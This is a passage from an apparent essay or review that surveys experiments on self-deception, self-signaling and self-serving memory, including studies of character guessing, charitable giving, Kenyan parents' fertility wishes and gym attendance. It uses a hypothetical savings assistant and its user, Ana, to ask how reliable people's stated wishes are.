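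In the second phase, the same characters came back in a different order. Before each one appeared, the students guessed whether it would be male or female, and then they classified it. The guess could be right only by chance. A correct guess and a correct classification each earned 2 cents.

Suppose a student guesses "male" and then sees a character full of circles. She can call it female and admit that she guessed wrong, or she can call it male. Calling it male lets her feel that she guessed correctly, but it will probably lose her 2 cents. It doesn't make her guess correct, because the earlier group has already fixed the answer.

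Mijović-Prelec and Prelec varied the temptation with a $40 bonus. In one group, the bonus went to the three students with the most accurate classifications, and in the other, to the three with the most accurate guesses. Nobody could improve their guessing, but each guess that a student confirmed would make the bonus seem a little more likely. The model therefore predicts that students will confirm more of their guesses in the group with the bonus for guessing.

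Students sometimes changed their minds about a character between the two phases. If they were merely inconsistent, they should have switched about as often to agree with their guess as to disagree with it.

| Second classification of a character | Bonus for classifying | Bonus for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first, agrees with the guess | 42.2% | 43.8% |
| Same as the first, contradicts the guess | 27.8% | 24.3% |
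| Changed, and now agrees with the guess | 18.3% | 23.4% |
| Changed, and now contradicts the guess | 11.7% | 8.6% |

In both groups, switches that made a guess look right outnumbered switches that made one look wrong, by 6.6 percentage points with the bonus for classifying and by 14.8 points with the bonus for guessing. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec also tested each student separately and report significant self-deception in 73 percent of the students with the bonus for guessing and 53 percent of the others. The gap may be wider, because 47 percent would fit their total of 50 self-deceiving students and their test of the difference between the groups better than 53 percent does.

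The effect of the bonus helps rule out a simpler explanation. A student who has just pressed the key for "male" might see the next character as male, or press the same key again out of inertia, without any wish to have guessed correctly. But this should happen equally in both groups. A bonus for guessing may still have strengthened the inertia by making students pay more attention to their guesses.

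In the first phase, the 30 most biased students classified 66.2 percent of the characters correctly, compared with 61.5 percent for the unbiased students, so they were not careless. In the second phase they fell to 62.8 percent and lost their advantage. At 2 cents a character, the fall cost them about 7 cents each, plus some chance of the $40 for those who could win it by classifying well. These students therefore gave up money for good news, but the experiment doesn't show that anyone would give up much. Ana could lose far more through a savings plan that doesn't suit her, though the loss would be years away.

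Mijović-Prelec and Prelec also tested whether confirming a guess made students more confident, by comparing each student's confidence in the second classification with their confidence in the first. A random guess contains no information about the character, so confirming it should not make anyone more confident. On average, though, students became more confident when they confirmed a guess and less confident when they contradicted one. The gain in confidence was greatest for students who confirmed about 65 percent of their guesses. The most biased students, who confirmed 76 percent on average, became no more confident when they confirmed a guess but lost some confidence when they contradicted one.

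Mijović-Prelec and Prelec see both kinds of self-deception in these results. A student who seems to have guessed right 60 percent of the time can believe it, but one who seems to have been right 75 percent of the time has reason to suspect herself. She may still keep confirming her guesses, because admitting her mistakes would rule out the bonus. She resembles the Ana who says "30%" only because she would believe "10%". But Mijović-Prelec and Prelec inferred awareness from how often students confirmed their guesses rather than measuring it. The average changes in confidence are weak evidence because they are significant only on one-tailed tests, while the peak at about 65 percent has stronger statistical support.

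The most biased students were also especially quick when they confirmed a guess. Searching a character for male features should take longer, so Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suspect that these students suppressed the evidence instead of reinterpreting it. Their speed fits poorly with two of the maneuvers Mele describes, discounting and misreading evidence, although selective attention could be fast. People usually answer quickly when they are confident, but this link was weaker among the most biased students. If the same is true of reports about wishes, an assistant should not assume that Ana means "20 percent" just because she says it without hesitating.

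Students were hardly more likely to change the gender they assigned to an ambiguous character than to a clear one. This seems to conflict with the finding that self-deception requires vagueness, but the students received no feedback on any character, so they had some leeway even with the clear ones.

### Choices about generosity and kindness

Many more people care whether they are generous than whether they can guess the gender of a Korean character, and economists have studied how people protect their belief in their own generosity when nobody is watching.

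Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, had people choose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each. About three quarters chose the equal split. In another version, people still chose between $6 and $5 for themselves, but could see which option was better for the stranger only by clicking a button, which was free. Many did not click, and when the hidden payoffs were the same as in the first version, only 38 percent chose the equal split.

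*Ignorance by choice* (Vu et al., 2023) combined 33,603 decisions from games of this type. When the free information was optional, about 40 percent of participants avoided it, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when participants received it automatically. Ana could likewise leave her pension forecast unopened, which would make it easier to tell the assistant that her later self won't mind.

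Grossman and van der Weele's model explains such ignorance as self-signaling. A person who takes $6 without looking can still think of herself as someone who would have shared if she had known. In this model, refusing to look is a bad sign about her altruism, as Fehr (2025) points out in a corrigendum to *Social Preferences*, but it is much less damaging than taking the money knowing the consequences.

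People may also fail to click a button because they are inattentive or confused. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2023) ran versions of the game that removed the threat to people's image but kept its other features. Many people still avoided the information. They estimate that self-image explains between 19 and 34 percent of the avoidance, so attributing all of it to self-deception would exaggerate the effect by a factor of roughly three to five. Similarly, Ana may leave the forecast unopened because she is busy.

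In *Political Identity*, Bursztyn and colleagues (2020) offered men in Pakistan about a fifth of a day's wage from the US government to tick a box expressing gratitude to it. Between a quarter and a third refused the money, even though they could have ticked the box anonymously. This shows that people will give up money to avoid making a statement that conflicts with who they think they are. It is weaker evidence that they do so because of what they would learn about themselves by making the statement, since a man who already knows he resents the United States may simply hate to thank it.

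Studies that vary how much a choice reveals, as Dubé, Luo and Fang did with their discounts, can separate these motives better. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe another, unpublished study by Dhar and Wertenbroch, which varied what choosing a food revealed about a person by changing the alternatives. Choosing an apple is evidence of self-control if the alternative is a cookie, but not if it is organic pasta. Consumers were willing to pay relatively more for the virtuous foods when the alternatives included tempting ones.

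Mechtenberg, Perino and colleagues (2024), in *Self-signaling in voting*, tried to change what a vote reveals about the voter. In November 2018, the Swiss voted on whether to subsidize farmers who leave the horns on their cattle. Supporters said this would spare animals the pain of having their horns burned off. Opponents said farmers would tie up their horned cattle instead, which might be just as bad. Before the ballot, Mechtenberg and colleagues told some randomly chosen voters about research suggesting that "good-hearted people tend to be good to animals." This made a vote for the subsidy better evidence of a good heart, without giving voters any reason to think the subsidy would help cows.

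Of those who received the message, 40.0 percent later said they had voted yes, compared with 36.4 percent of those who received no message. Mechtenberg and colleagues estimated a difference of 6.8 percentage points from 768 reported votes, after adjusting for the voters' earlier attitudes and other characteristics.

Mechtenberg and colleagues had expected the message to make people avoid the arguments against the subsidy, but nearly four in five participants chose to read both sides, with or without the message. Instead, the message made participants agree more with the arguments in favor. With controls, the researchers estimate that this greater agreement accounts for 16 to 32 percent of the effect on voting. So if an assistant showed Ana balanced facts about her savings, she could read them all and still reach the conclusion she wanted.

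One reason to be careful with this result is that a contrary message, that people who care about animals are not necessarily kind-hearted, had no detectable effect. Mechtenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the first message might have worked by drawing attention to animal welfare or by hinting at the answer the researchers hoped for. They also relied on people's own reports of how they voted. If the message changed only those reports, the result would be poor evidence about voting but would still show how easily a remark about good character can change what people report.

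### A bracelet as a reminder

Much of this evidence is indirect, because the experimenters did not vary how much an act would matter to a person's future self-image. Van der Weele and von Siemens (2014) varied this in *Bracelets of Pride and Guilt?* by fastening a cloth bracelet to the wrist of each of 122 students in Frankfurt. They gave each student 20 euros to divide between themselves and the Red Cross's work in Syria. They told 58 students that the bracelet would be cut off right after the decision. The other 64 knew that they would have to wear it for two weeks, as a private reminder of the experiment, to collect another 10 euros. The first group could also earn the 10 euros by coming back after two weeks.

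If people give partly to think well of themselves later, those who expect to remember the gift should give more. The students with the lasting bracelet expected to remember the experiment more often, averaging 4.02 on a five-point scale compared with 3.00 for the others. But they gave an average of 6.86 euros, while the others gave 7.09. The difference is far from significant, and the sample was large enough to make even a medium-sized effect unlikely, though not a small one. Van der Weele and von Siemens also found no effect among women, among men, or among people who gave to charity only occasionally and so might be least sure of their own generosity.

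The later journal version, *Bracelets of Pride and Guilt?* (2020), reports two experiments and again finds no evidence of self-signaling. Its explanation is that the students protected their self-image by making up self-serving reasons for what they had done, instead of by donating more. If so, that would be a problem for Ana's assistant, because a person who can excuse herself this way has no need to give anything up, and the assistant may hear only the excuse.

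The bracelet tests Bénabou and Tirole's model better than Bodner and Prelec's. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people act to impress a forgetful later self, whereas in Bodner and Prelec's, a student could enjoy feeling generous whether or not she kept the bracelet.

A 2009 experiment by Grossman, described by van der Weele and von Siemens, is a more direct problem for Bodner and Prelec's model. Grossman varied the probability that a person's decision about sharing money would take effect, which is like varying k in the example of Ana's savings plan. The model predicts that people will give more when this probability is low, but they did not. Bodner's experiments on charitable pledges had the opposite result.

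One possible reason is that a low probability also gives a person who keeps the money an excuse, since she can tell herself that her choice probably would not have counted anyway. *Actions and the Self* compares these two motives by varying the probability that people's decisions to return money in a trust game would take effect, and reports that self-deception was common. We therefore can't safely assume that Ana will flatter herself more whenever her answers matter less, because she might become more willing to excuse herself instead.

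### Self-image or reputation?

A more general objection is that people in these experiments may care what others think of them rather than what they think of themselves. Experimenters usually reply that the choices were anonymous. Wolff (2025), in *Self-Image, Self-Signaling, and the Socially Adapted Mind*, argues that anonymity doesn't rule this out, because people bring into the laboratory habits that serve them well in everyday life, where others are usually watching.

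The moral wiggle room game illustrates this. In an earlier version of the argument, Wolff (2022) notes that outside the laboratory, a person who avoids finding out whom she is hurting can later say that she didn't know. If people learn that this protects them from blame, they may keep doing it even when nobody is there to blame them. Wolff considers this explanation simpler because it doesn't require one part of the mind to send signals that another part can't see through.

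Wolff also argues from evolution that natural selection can favor a mental mechanism only if it affects what happens outside the mind. A good reputation helps people survive or reproduce, but merely feeling good about oneself does not. He therefore suggests that the self-image people want is really the reputation they want. He cites research in which people's self-esteem depends on how much others value them. He also cites research that finds a motive to see oneself positively in North America but not in East Asia, where people gain more by fulfilling their obligations to a group.

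The evolutionary argument is a weaker objection than it seems, because people can pursue for its own sake a desire that evolved for its useful effects, as they do when they eat sweets. A wish to think well of oneself could have evolved because it protects one's reputation or, as Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest, because it rewards persistence in long projects. In either case, people would now be acting on that wish. Bénabou and Henkel also accept that the real or imagined judgment of others helps to shape self-image, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

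The claim about habits is harder to answer, because a habit can explain almost any private behavior that would have looked good in public. It fits the cold-water experiment fairly well, since appearing healthy is useful. It fits the experiment with Korean characters less well. People may habitually defend their predictions, but Wolff would have to explain why they did so more when the bonus depended on guessing.

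Two of the studies also varied the audience. Mechtenberg and colleagues told some participants that they would later discuss their vote online with someone who agreed or disagreed with them. Expecting this discussion had no overall effect on voting, although the message about good-hearted people did. But the voters were probably already discussing the ballot with friends and neighbors, so one more conversation may have made little difference. In Pakistan, fewer men turned down the money when they expected others to see their decision. So some of the men who refused in private were not doing what would have looked best to the people around them, though refusing may still have been a habit they learned among other people.

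On the self-signaling account, Ana flatters herself less as the loss from an unsuitable plan grows. If Wolff is right, her "20 percent" is still a non-strategic distortion, but it would depend on how closely the conversation resembles the ones in which she learned to look good. She might then answer an assistant that talks like a friend differently than she would if she were entering a number on a form.

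## Self-serving memories of past wishes and expectations of future conduct

When the assistant asks Ana how much to save, she has had two years of paydays to learn how patient she is. If she answers "20 percent", it may be only partly because she enjoys saying it. She may also have noticed, believed and remembered the wrong things. Bénabou and Henkel divide the history of a belief about oneself into stages, and someone who wants to think well of herself can distort the belief at each one.

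Ana starts with a rough idea of how patient she is. She can look for evidence about it, or avoid evidence by leaving a bank statement unopened. When she sees evidence anyway, she can accept it or explain it away, and later remember or forget it. She uses the evidence she has accepted and remembered to predict how she will behave next year, and tells the assistant her prediction. If she later forgets why she said it, her own report becomes new evidence about her patience.

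Bénabou and Henkel think that people who avoid information usually suspect what it contains, so Ana is most likely to leave the statement unopened after an expensive month. But the wish not to know is often weak. Bénabou and Henkel describe an experiment by Serra-Garcia and Szech in which people chose between taking some money for themselves and donating the contents of an envelope, which held either $10 for charity or nothing. People could open the envelope before choosing, but almost half left it closed. That share fell to about 30 percent when leaving it closed cost 10 cents, and rose to about 70 percent when opening it cost 10 cents.

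### Why a self-aware person would be right on average

Suppose Ana left her savings alone after 8 of the past 24 monthly paydays and took half of them back after the other 16. She remembers all 8 of the good months but only 4 of the bad ones. If she assumes that the 12 months she has forgotten were like the ones she remembers, she will conclude that she leaves her savings alone two thirds of the time, when the true figure is one third.

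Suppose she knows she never forgets a good month. She will count every blank month as a bad one and arrive at one third. If she forgot some good months too, she could still estimate how many of the blanks were good, provided she knew how often she forgot each kind. Her estimate might be too high in one year and too low in another, but the errors would cancel out over many years. The same reasoning applies to the earlier stages. Someone who knows she opens only the statements she expects to enjoy will treat an unopened one as bad news.

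The point about rationally interpreting one's own statements also applies to memory. According to Bénabou and Henkel, a person who fully understands these habits cannot be biased on average. She still has a reason to avoid evidence if being certain that she is impatient would hurt her more than being certain that she is patient would please her. Avoiding it makes her self-image vaguer but no better. To be biased on average, she has to take her own memory at least partly at face value.

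Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky (2024) show mathematically in *Biased Memory and Perceptions of Self-Control* that this naivety can survive experience. The naive Ana believes that she leaves her savings alone two thirds of the time, and that she forgets half of all months, whether good or bad. Out of 24 months, she would expect to remember 8 good ones and 4 bad ones. That is exactly what she does remember, so her memory can't show her the mistake. In their model, a biased belief can last in this way only if people forget selectively and underestimate how selectively they forget.

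### What people gain from a flattering belief

People may hold a flattering belief for pleasure, to keep themselves at a task or to persuade others, and when the belief is rosiest should depend on the motive. Ana has reason to hold a belief that is only pleasant all year round, but if it also helps her make an effort, she has most reason to hold it just before the effort is due. Bönisch and colleagues, whose work Bénabou and Henkel review, repeatedly asked students how much studying would improve their exam results. Their estimates rose by about 20 percent as the exams approached and fell sharply afterwards. The researchers controlled for ability and earlier effort, so the students are unlikely to have just learned something new about the value of studying. If Ana is like them, her answer to the assistant may be highest when she is trying hardest to save.

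A belief held only for pleasure is more likely to do harm. Bénabou and Henkel give the example of someone who overrates her own generosity and gives away more than makes her happy.

A study by Wang, Wang and Ye shows that a motive can directly affect how people read plain evidence. In a year when China's national university entrance exam fell during Ramadan, they showed Muslim students a graph of how much fasting lowers exam scores and paid them to read the size of the effect accurately. The students still underestimated it by a large amount. Another group, who first read arguments by Muslim clerics that students may postpone the fast during exams, underestimated the effect half as often. Both groups saw the same graph, so poor graph reading can't explain the difference.

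### Good and bad news about intelligence

Most studies of how people weigh news about themselves use intelligence tests, because nearly everyone cares about the result and the tests are easy to score. In an experiment by Möbius and colleagues, which Bénabou and Henkel describe, people took a test and stated the probability that they had scored in the top half. They then received four messages about whether they had, each with a 75 percent chance of being true. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts at 50 percent should rise to 75 percent after one favorable message and return to 50 after an unfavorable one. People adjusted roughly as much as they should to favorable messages but too little to unfavorable ones, so an even mixture of news would raise their confidence. They did not do this when the messages were about a robot's score. Their inflated confidence also made them more willing to compete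 in a tournament instead of earning a fixed rate per piece of work.

Eil and Rao found the same asymmetry when they put people in groups of ten and told them three times whether they had scored above or below another member. They found it again for ratings of attractiveness after speed dating, but not for a meaningless ranking by cards. At the end, people who thought they were near the top of their group would pay to learn their exact rank, while those who thought they were near the bottom wanted to be paid to hear it.

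Other experimenters have looked for this asymmetry and not found it. Burro and Castagnetti (2024), in *The ego is no fool*, list four such studies, including one by Coutts. In their own experiment, people guessed their rank on an intelligence test after receiving a message from someone who knew it. In one condition, the sender earned more if they guessed high. People were no more likely to believe these messages than similar messages about a random number. They knew the sender could gain by flattering them and seem to have allowed for it, but Ana has no such warning when she flatters herself.

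An experiment by Drobner suggests one reason for the mixed results. People updated their beliefs too optimistically only when they did not expect to learn their true rank soon afterwards. A flattering belief gives little pleasure to people who know they will learn the truth within the hour, as Coutts's participants did.

A test of intelligence and a ranking by cards also differ in ways other than how much people care about them. For example, people come to the test with firmer opinions about how well they will do. Drobner and Goerg (2022), in *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information*, avoided this problem by giving all 419 participants the same test and changing only how much it seemed to matter. After participants had stated their initial beliefs, half read an article arguing that such tests predict income and health, and half read one arguing that they do not measure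 intelligence. Everyone then received two messages about their performance, each with a two-thirds chance of being true. The first group ended up 4.8 percentage points more confident than the second that they had scored in the top half. This is good evidence of a motive, but the effect is modest.

Drobner and Goerg also found that people who received more bad news later described the test as less relevant to their studies and careers, and said they had put less effort into it. Most of this effect came from a minority whose beliefs had become more pessimistic. So people who accept bad news may protect themselves by deciding that what it measures is unimportant. If the assistant showed Ana a low balance, she might accept the figure but decide that saving money is not a test of patience.

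Drobner's explanation, like Mele's argument about the consequences of mistakes, suggests that Ana will be more realistic about her next balance than about how she will feel at seventy. But an assistant could not safely generalize from one subject to another. When Buser and colleagues gave people three tests, those who discounted bad news about one did not reliably discount it about the others. Ana might flatter herself about her fitness but be objective about money.

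### Bad news a month later

People can accept bad news when they hear it and forget it later. In a study by Zimmermann, again described by Bénabou and Henkel, people received noisy feedback on how they ranked on an intelligence test. Those who stated their beliefs immediately gave good and bad news equal weight. Among those asked a month later, good news still had a strong effect on beliefs, but bad news had almost none. They were also less likely to remember the feedback, or even the test, if the feedback had been bad.

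Zimmermann then offered some people ten times as much for an accurate answer, without warning them beforehand that he would ask. This made no difference to those who had received good news, but it largely brought back the effect of the bad news. So the people who had received bad news could still retrieve the memory when they had enough reason to.

People sometimes also remember things that never happened. Chew, Huang and Zhao had people solve four puzzles and, several months later, showed them those puzzles with the solutions and two others they had never seen. People forgot failures more often than successes and remembered some failures as successes. Some said they had correctly solved the new puzzles.

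Huffman, Raymond and Shvets found a similar pattern among about 230 store managers, whose pay depended heavily on their quarterly rank. Nearly half predicted a better rank than their record justified. About 56 percent remembered an earlier rank as better than it was, and 24 percent as worse. Managers who had done badly misremembered their rank by more than 30 places on average, while the best performers were much more accurate. The managers had nothing to gain by lying, since they knew the researchers had the rankings and would pay for accuracy.

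However, Sial and colleagues point out that people can show this pattern without forgetting failures any faster than successes. A manager who thinks she is good at her job but has forgotten last spring's rank will guess that it was high, which will look like good memory if she is right and self-serving memory if she is wrong. The managers' errors could therefore come from optimistic guesses about quarters they had forgotten, though this doesn't explain their optimism. Zimmermann's experiment is better evidence of selective forgetting, because he also asked whether people remembered receiving the feedback.

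### How many children Kenyan parents once wanted

Ana's old instruction to save 20 percent records a wish, not a score, and people might remember wishes differently from scores. In *Selective Memory around Big Life Decisions*, Müller (2022) compared people's memories of a past wish with a record of it. A long-running survey in Kenya had asked 3,936 women and men how many children they wanted when they were about 22. Ten or eleven years later, interviewers asked them again, and also asked how many they had wanted at the time of the earlier interview.

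Most of the women had changed their minds: 54 percent now wanted more children than before, and 18 percent wanted fewer. When researchers asked women in the survey at age 19 whether they would rather have one child more or one child fewer than the number they had named, 74 percent said fewer. Few could imagine wanting more children under any of 19 scenarios about their health, money, marriage and children. These young women were wrong about what they would later want, but the mistake didn't flatter them in any obvious way.

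The respondents were not much better at remembering what they had wanted. Only 34 percent correctly recalled the number of children they had once said they wanted, while 43 percent overstated it and 23 percent understated it. On average, the women had wanted 3.19 children, now wanted 3.92, and remembered having wanted 3.61. Müller estimates that what people remembered wanting depended more on what they wanted now (a weight of 0.58) than on what they had actually wanted (0.40). If memory for savings rates worked the same way, and Ana had once wanted to save 20 percent but now wanted to save 10, she would remember having wanted to save about 14.

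People could make this error without any motive, by assuming that they have always wanted what they want now. To look for a motive, Müller focused on the 29 percent who already had more children than they had once wanted. To remember accurately, they would have to admit that they had not planned one of their children, or that their lives had not gone as they intended. Only 26 percent of them remembered their old answer correctly, compared with 39 percent of the others.

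Müller then offered some respondents 20 or 40 shillings for a correct answer, which was one third or two thirds of what they typically earned in an hour. The money raised the share of correct answers from 34 to 44 percent among people who did not have more children than they had wanted, but only from 24 to 26 percent among those who did. Payment improved both groups' memory of who had been Kenya's vice president by 16 or 17 percentage points, so both responded to money in general. Both also tried to answer the question on children, thinking about it for 10 to 12 seconds longer when money was at stake. Müller concludes that the parents with more children than they had wanted had probably lost the memory and were not just suppressing it. Zimmermann's participants could still recover theirs, but they had had only a month to forget, and he raised the reward tenfold.

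Respondents could also look up their old answer alone on a tablet just by reminding the interviewer at the end of the survey. In the first wave of interviews, adding 20 shillings to this offer raised the share who accepted by 20 percentage points among people without extra children, but by only 8 points among those with extra children. Some of these parents apparently gave up money to avoid seeing what they had once said, which is hard to explain as mere forgetting.

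The evidence for a motive has weak points, though. The comparison between the two groups and the two memory questions has a p-value of 0.1, which falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The parents with extra children avoided their old answers in the first wave but not in the second. Müller attributes this to the second survey being shorter, which gave people 19 minutes instead of 30 to forget the offer. This explanation is reasonable, but he proposed it after seeing the difference.

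Alternatively, the births themselves might interfere with the memory of having wanted fewer children. Müller replies that people who still had far fewer children than they had once wanted made the opposite error. Among those who were three children short, the ones who had since lowered their wishes understated the old number by 1.06 on average, while the rest overstated it by 0.34. This counts against interference from births, but it doesn't show a motive for misremembering, because people who merely read their present wishes into the past would make the same errors.

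Self-serving motives and ordinary memory errors may also work together. Maier and Quint (2025), in *The Interaction of Memory Imperfections*, start from the fact that people tend to recall things that resemble what is in front of them. In their model, people who make little effort to remember find it easier to use this tendency in their own favor. If Ana had just packed her lunch, she would then readily recall other thrifty days and take them as typical.

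So Müller gives strong evidence that people misremember their old wishes as closer to their present ones, and suggestive evidence that some of them do so because they want to. They probably weren't lying to the interviewers, who told many respondents that their old answers were on record. Those respondents remembered no more accurately than the others. Whether or not Ana wants to misremember, what she tells the assistant about her earlier self partly repeats what she wants now.

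The change also seems to take time. Müller calculates from the ages of the respondents' children that the average parent would need about three years to remember having always wanted a first extra child, nine years for a second and thirteen for a third. The revised memories may also affect other people. Parents who overstated their old wishes advised a typical 18-year-old to have 0.56 more children than other respondents advised, and their advice matched what they remembered wanting more closely than what they had actually wanted.

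According to Bénabou and Henkel, Sprengholz and colleagues found something similar for attitudes in several countries. In 2022, people remembered their 2020 views of Covid-19 as closer to their current views than they had been. The direction of the error depended on whether they were vaccinated and how strongly they identified with that choice. One would expect identity to matter in this way if people wanted their past views to fit who they had become.

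### Remembering good behavior when a treat is on offer

According to Virginia Tech's *Battling for Balance* (2017), the marketing researcher Frank May found that when people have a chance to indulge themselves, they may distort their memories of past behavior to justify it, for instance by telling themselves that they have kept to their diet lately. Impulsive people are more likely to do this. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Distorting the past*, impulsive people's memories of an earlier indulgence differed from other people's only while more M&M's were available. When the experimenters took the sweets away, both groups gave similar estimates of the calories.

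All the participants were remembering something that had already happened, so the sweets could have affected only how they remembered it. This makes a motive a more plausible explanation than generally poor memory. It also means that Ana's account of her past could depend on what she is about to do. She might remember last month as frugal when she asks the assistant to release money for a coat, and remember it more accurately a week later.

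Carlson and colleagues found that people who divided money with a stranger later remembered giving more than they had. Their memories were not biased when a computer had made the division. We would expect this pattern if people misremember to protect their opinion of themselves.

In *Remembering past present biases*, Bakó, Ertl and Kiss (2026) studied how well people remember their earlier choices between rewards at different times. People who gave extra weight to immediate rewards remembered fewer of their choices correctly than people whose choices were consistent over time, and they may have remembered their choices as more virtuous than they were. If so, an assistant would get the least reliable history from people whose present wishes differ most from their earlier ones.

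### Gym visits remembered and expected

When Ana says that she will save 20 percent, she is predicting her own self-control. Gyms are a good place to test such predictions, because members know from experience how often they go and have to swipe a card to get in. Sial and colleagues analyzed 1,242 members of a gym in the American Midwest who had taken part in an experiment that Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) describe in *Who Chooses Commitment?*

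The members thought they had gone on 32 percent of the past 100 days, but the card records showed 23 percent. Bénabou and Henkel report that more than 70 percent of them overestimated their attendance. They were even more optimistic about the next four weeks. Without any payment for going, they expected to go on 41 percent of days (about 11 visits) and went on 26 percent (about 7).

Sial and colleagues infer from the pattern of errors that members remembered visits better than absences. Members remembered almost one more visit for each additional visit they had made, so they can't have forgotten many. Yet their totals were too high, so they must have forgotten some absences and falsely remembered visits on those days. The researchers estimate that members were at least 19 percentage points more likely to remember a visit than an absence.

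People might remember gym visits better even without vanity, because going to the gym is an event and staying at home usually isn't. The main analysis doesn't distinguish between these explanations, although in another version of the paper Sial and colleagues report suggestive evidence that the memories are motivated. Savings could provide a better test. Ana does something when she takes money out and nothing when she leaves it alone, so remembering events better would make her underrate her patience, whereas a wish to think well of herself would make her overrate it.

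Members who overestimated their past attendance by 10 percentage points more also overestimated their future attendance by about 3 points more. Sial and colleagues tested whether members were misjudging their self-control by looking at how much they would pay for a scheme that rewarded them for each visit. A member who trusts her self-control should value the scheme only for the money she expects to earn, while one who knows she will skip visits she now wants to make should pay more than that, because the scheme will get her to go.

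| | Members who overestimated past visits less | Members who overestimated past visits more |
|---|---|---|
| Extra they would pay for each added visit | $2.53 | $0.97 |
| Weight they gave to later benefits | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Weight they expected to give to them in future | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Share of their self-control problem they knew about | 47% | 25% |

In the model that produced these weights, 1 means that a person has no self-control problem, and 0.5 means she counts later benefits at half their value when she decides whether to go today. The two groups had almost the same self-control, but the group with the rosier memories knew less about the limits of its self-control.

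The same members were more willing to sign a contract to go. The researchers offered a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if the person visited at least a set number of times, such as 12 in four weeks. The second option can never pay more, so it seems useful only for forcing oneself to go. But people with rosier memories chose it more often, probably because they expected to go that often anyway and saw little risk. Bénabou and Henkel summarize the study as finding that biased memories lower the demand for commitment devices, which is true of the paid incentives but not of the contracts. If Ana readily agreed to lock her savings away, the assistant could not conclude that she knew her own weakness, because she might be so sure of her patience that the lock seemed harmless.

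Sial and colleagues warn against concluding that bad memories cause overconfidence, because people who start out overconfident will also assume they went on days they have forgotten. Members' forecasts were also higher than their memories, so they cannot simply have projected the past they remembered. Some may have expected to be less busy than before. The researchers tested this and found that misjudging how inconvenient visits would be could explain the optimistic forecasts. It could not explain why people with rosier memories would pay less for an incentive to go, so at least part of the error seems to be about self-control.

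Gym members in Quebec made a similar mistake. Garon, Masse and Michaud (2013), in *Health Club Attendance, Expectations and Self-Control*, found that 41 percent of members with long contracts would have done better to pay for each visit. Almost all had chosen correctly for the number of visits they expected to make, so the error was in their forecasts rather than their arithmetic. Some may also have signed a long contract to push themselves to go.

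People can remain optimistic about their self-control even after seeing a record of their past behavior. Before making their forecasts, some members in Sial and colleagues' study saw a graph of their own visits over the previous 20 weeks. The graph alone changed neither their forecasts nor their view of their self-control. In later waves, the researchers also told people that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by an average of one day a week, which lowered the forecasts somewhat. People may learn more easily from other people's mistakes than from their own record, or they may just have found the graph hard to interpret.

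The researchers did not ask members to predict how often other people would go to the gym, so the predictions don't show whether members had a motive for being optimistic or were just bad at predicting gym attendance. A motive would be more likely if members were realistic about others and optimistic only about themselves than if they were equally optimistic about everyone.

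## How the question and the listener change the answer

On the same evening, Ana's assistant could ask her "How much would you ideally like to save?" or "Shall I move 600 euros into savings tonight?" If she answers "20 percent of my pay" to the first or "yes" to the second, the amount is the same. She gives nothing up by answering the first, but saying yes to the second leaves her with 600 euros less to spend this month. Her memories and forecasts are the same either way, so if her answers don't match, the wording of the question is probably the reason.

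### Wishes that cost nothing to state

People often say they would pay more for something than they actually pay when the money is real, a gap economists call *hypothetical bias*. Bénabou and Henkel cite several meta-analyses in which the hypothetical amounts were far higher than the real ones, and they attribute part of the gap to self-image. When a question is hypothetical, k, the chance that a report decides the plan, is zero, so people can give a generous answer and think better of themselves without paying anything. If this explanation is right, the gap should be largest for choices that reflect on the person's character.

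*Self-image and valuation of moral goods* (Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter, 2012) compared how people valued a restaurant voucher and a contribution to a WWF project to preserve endangered animals. People valued the WWF project significantly more when the choice was hypothetical than when they had to pay. The voucher showed no such gap, so the difference for the WWF project wasn't simply due to carelessness with imaginary money.

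Most people know what a restaurant meal is worth to them but have never had to price the survival of a species. They may therefore guess too high, but another study that Bénabou and Henkel review makes this explanation less likely. Bénabou, Falk and Henkel found that people were much more willing to give up money for a good cause when their choice had no consequences than when it might be carried out. They found no such gap in the trolley dilemma, where a person must decide whether to sacrifice one life to save several, even though few people have any practice with that choice either. Neither option benefits the person choosing, and people disagree about which one is right, so the dilemma has no obviously flattering answer.

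Grossman's result on sharing money fits less well. People were slightly more generous when their choice took effect only one time in three, but the difference wasn't significant. Perhaps people indulge themselves only when nothing is at stake, though the self-signaling model doesn't predict that. Most of what Ana tells her assistant is probably neither purely hypothetical nor certain to affect her savings, because she doesn't know which remarks will.

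Answers to hypothetical questions can also influence later choices that involve real money. Svedsäter and Johansson-Stenman (2003), in *Self Image and Choice Experiments*, measured how much people would pay to support two WWF campaigns. The amounts were highest when the choices were hypothetical, lower when people made real choices after hypothetical ones, and lowest when they made real choices straight away. In *Measuring Hypothetical Bias in Choice Experiments*, the same two economists attribute this kind of carry-over to people's wish to act consistently with what they have said they would do.

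So if Ana tells the assistant on Sunday that she would love to save 30 percent, she may agree to a larger transfer on Monday than she would have without the conversation. The assistant might take Monday's answer as independent confirmation of Sunday's, when Sunday's answer partly caused it. Monday's answer could also be too high, because Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter also found evidence that people value the moral good more in an experiment than outside it, even when they pay with real money.

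### One price or a list of prices

Researchers can measure how much someone values a thing by asking whether she would give up a certain sum for it, or by having her list what she would do at each of many prices. In the second method, a computer draws one of the prices at random and carries out the choice she made for it. *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns* (Bénabou, Falk and colleagues, 2024) shows why a person who cares about her image may answer differently under the two methods, while a person who doesn't should give the same answer under both.

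They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who differ in how much they care about a cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donation is worth 120 euros to Alice and 50 euros to Bob, and that Bob would like to see himself as someone like Alice. If he is asked to give up 60 euros for the donation, agreeing as Alice would costs him only 10. On a list of prices from 0 to 200 euros, he would have to claim that he would donate at every price up to 120. There is a 35 percent chance that the computer draws a price between 50 and 120, in which case he loses 35 euros on average, so his expected loss is 12.25 euros. If feeling like Alice is worth 11 euros to him, he is tempted to exaggerate when asked the single question but not when filling in the list.

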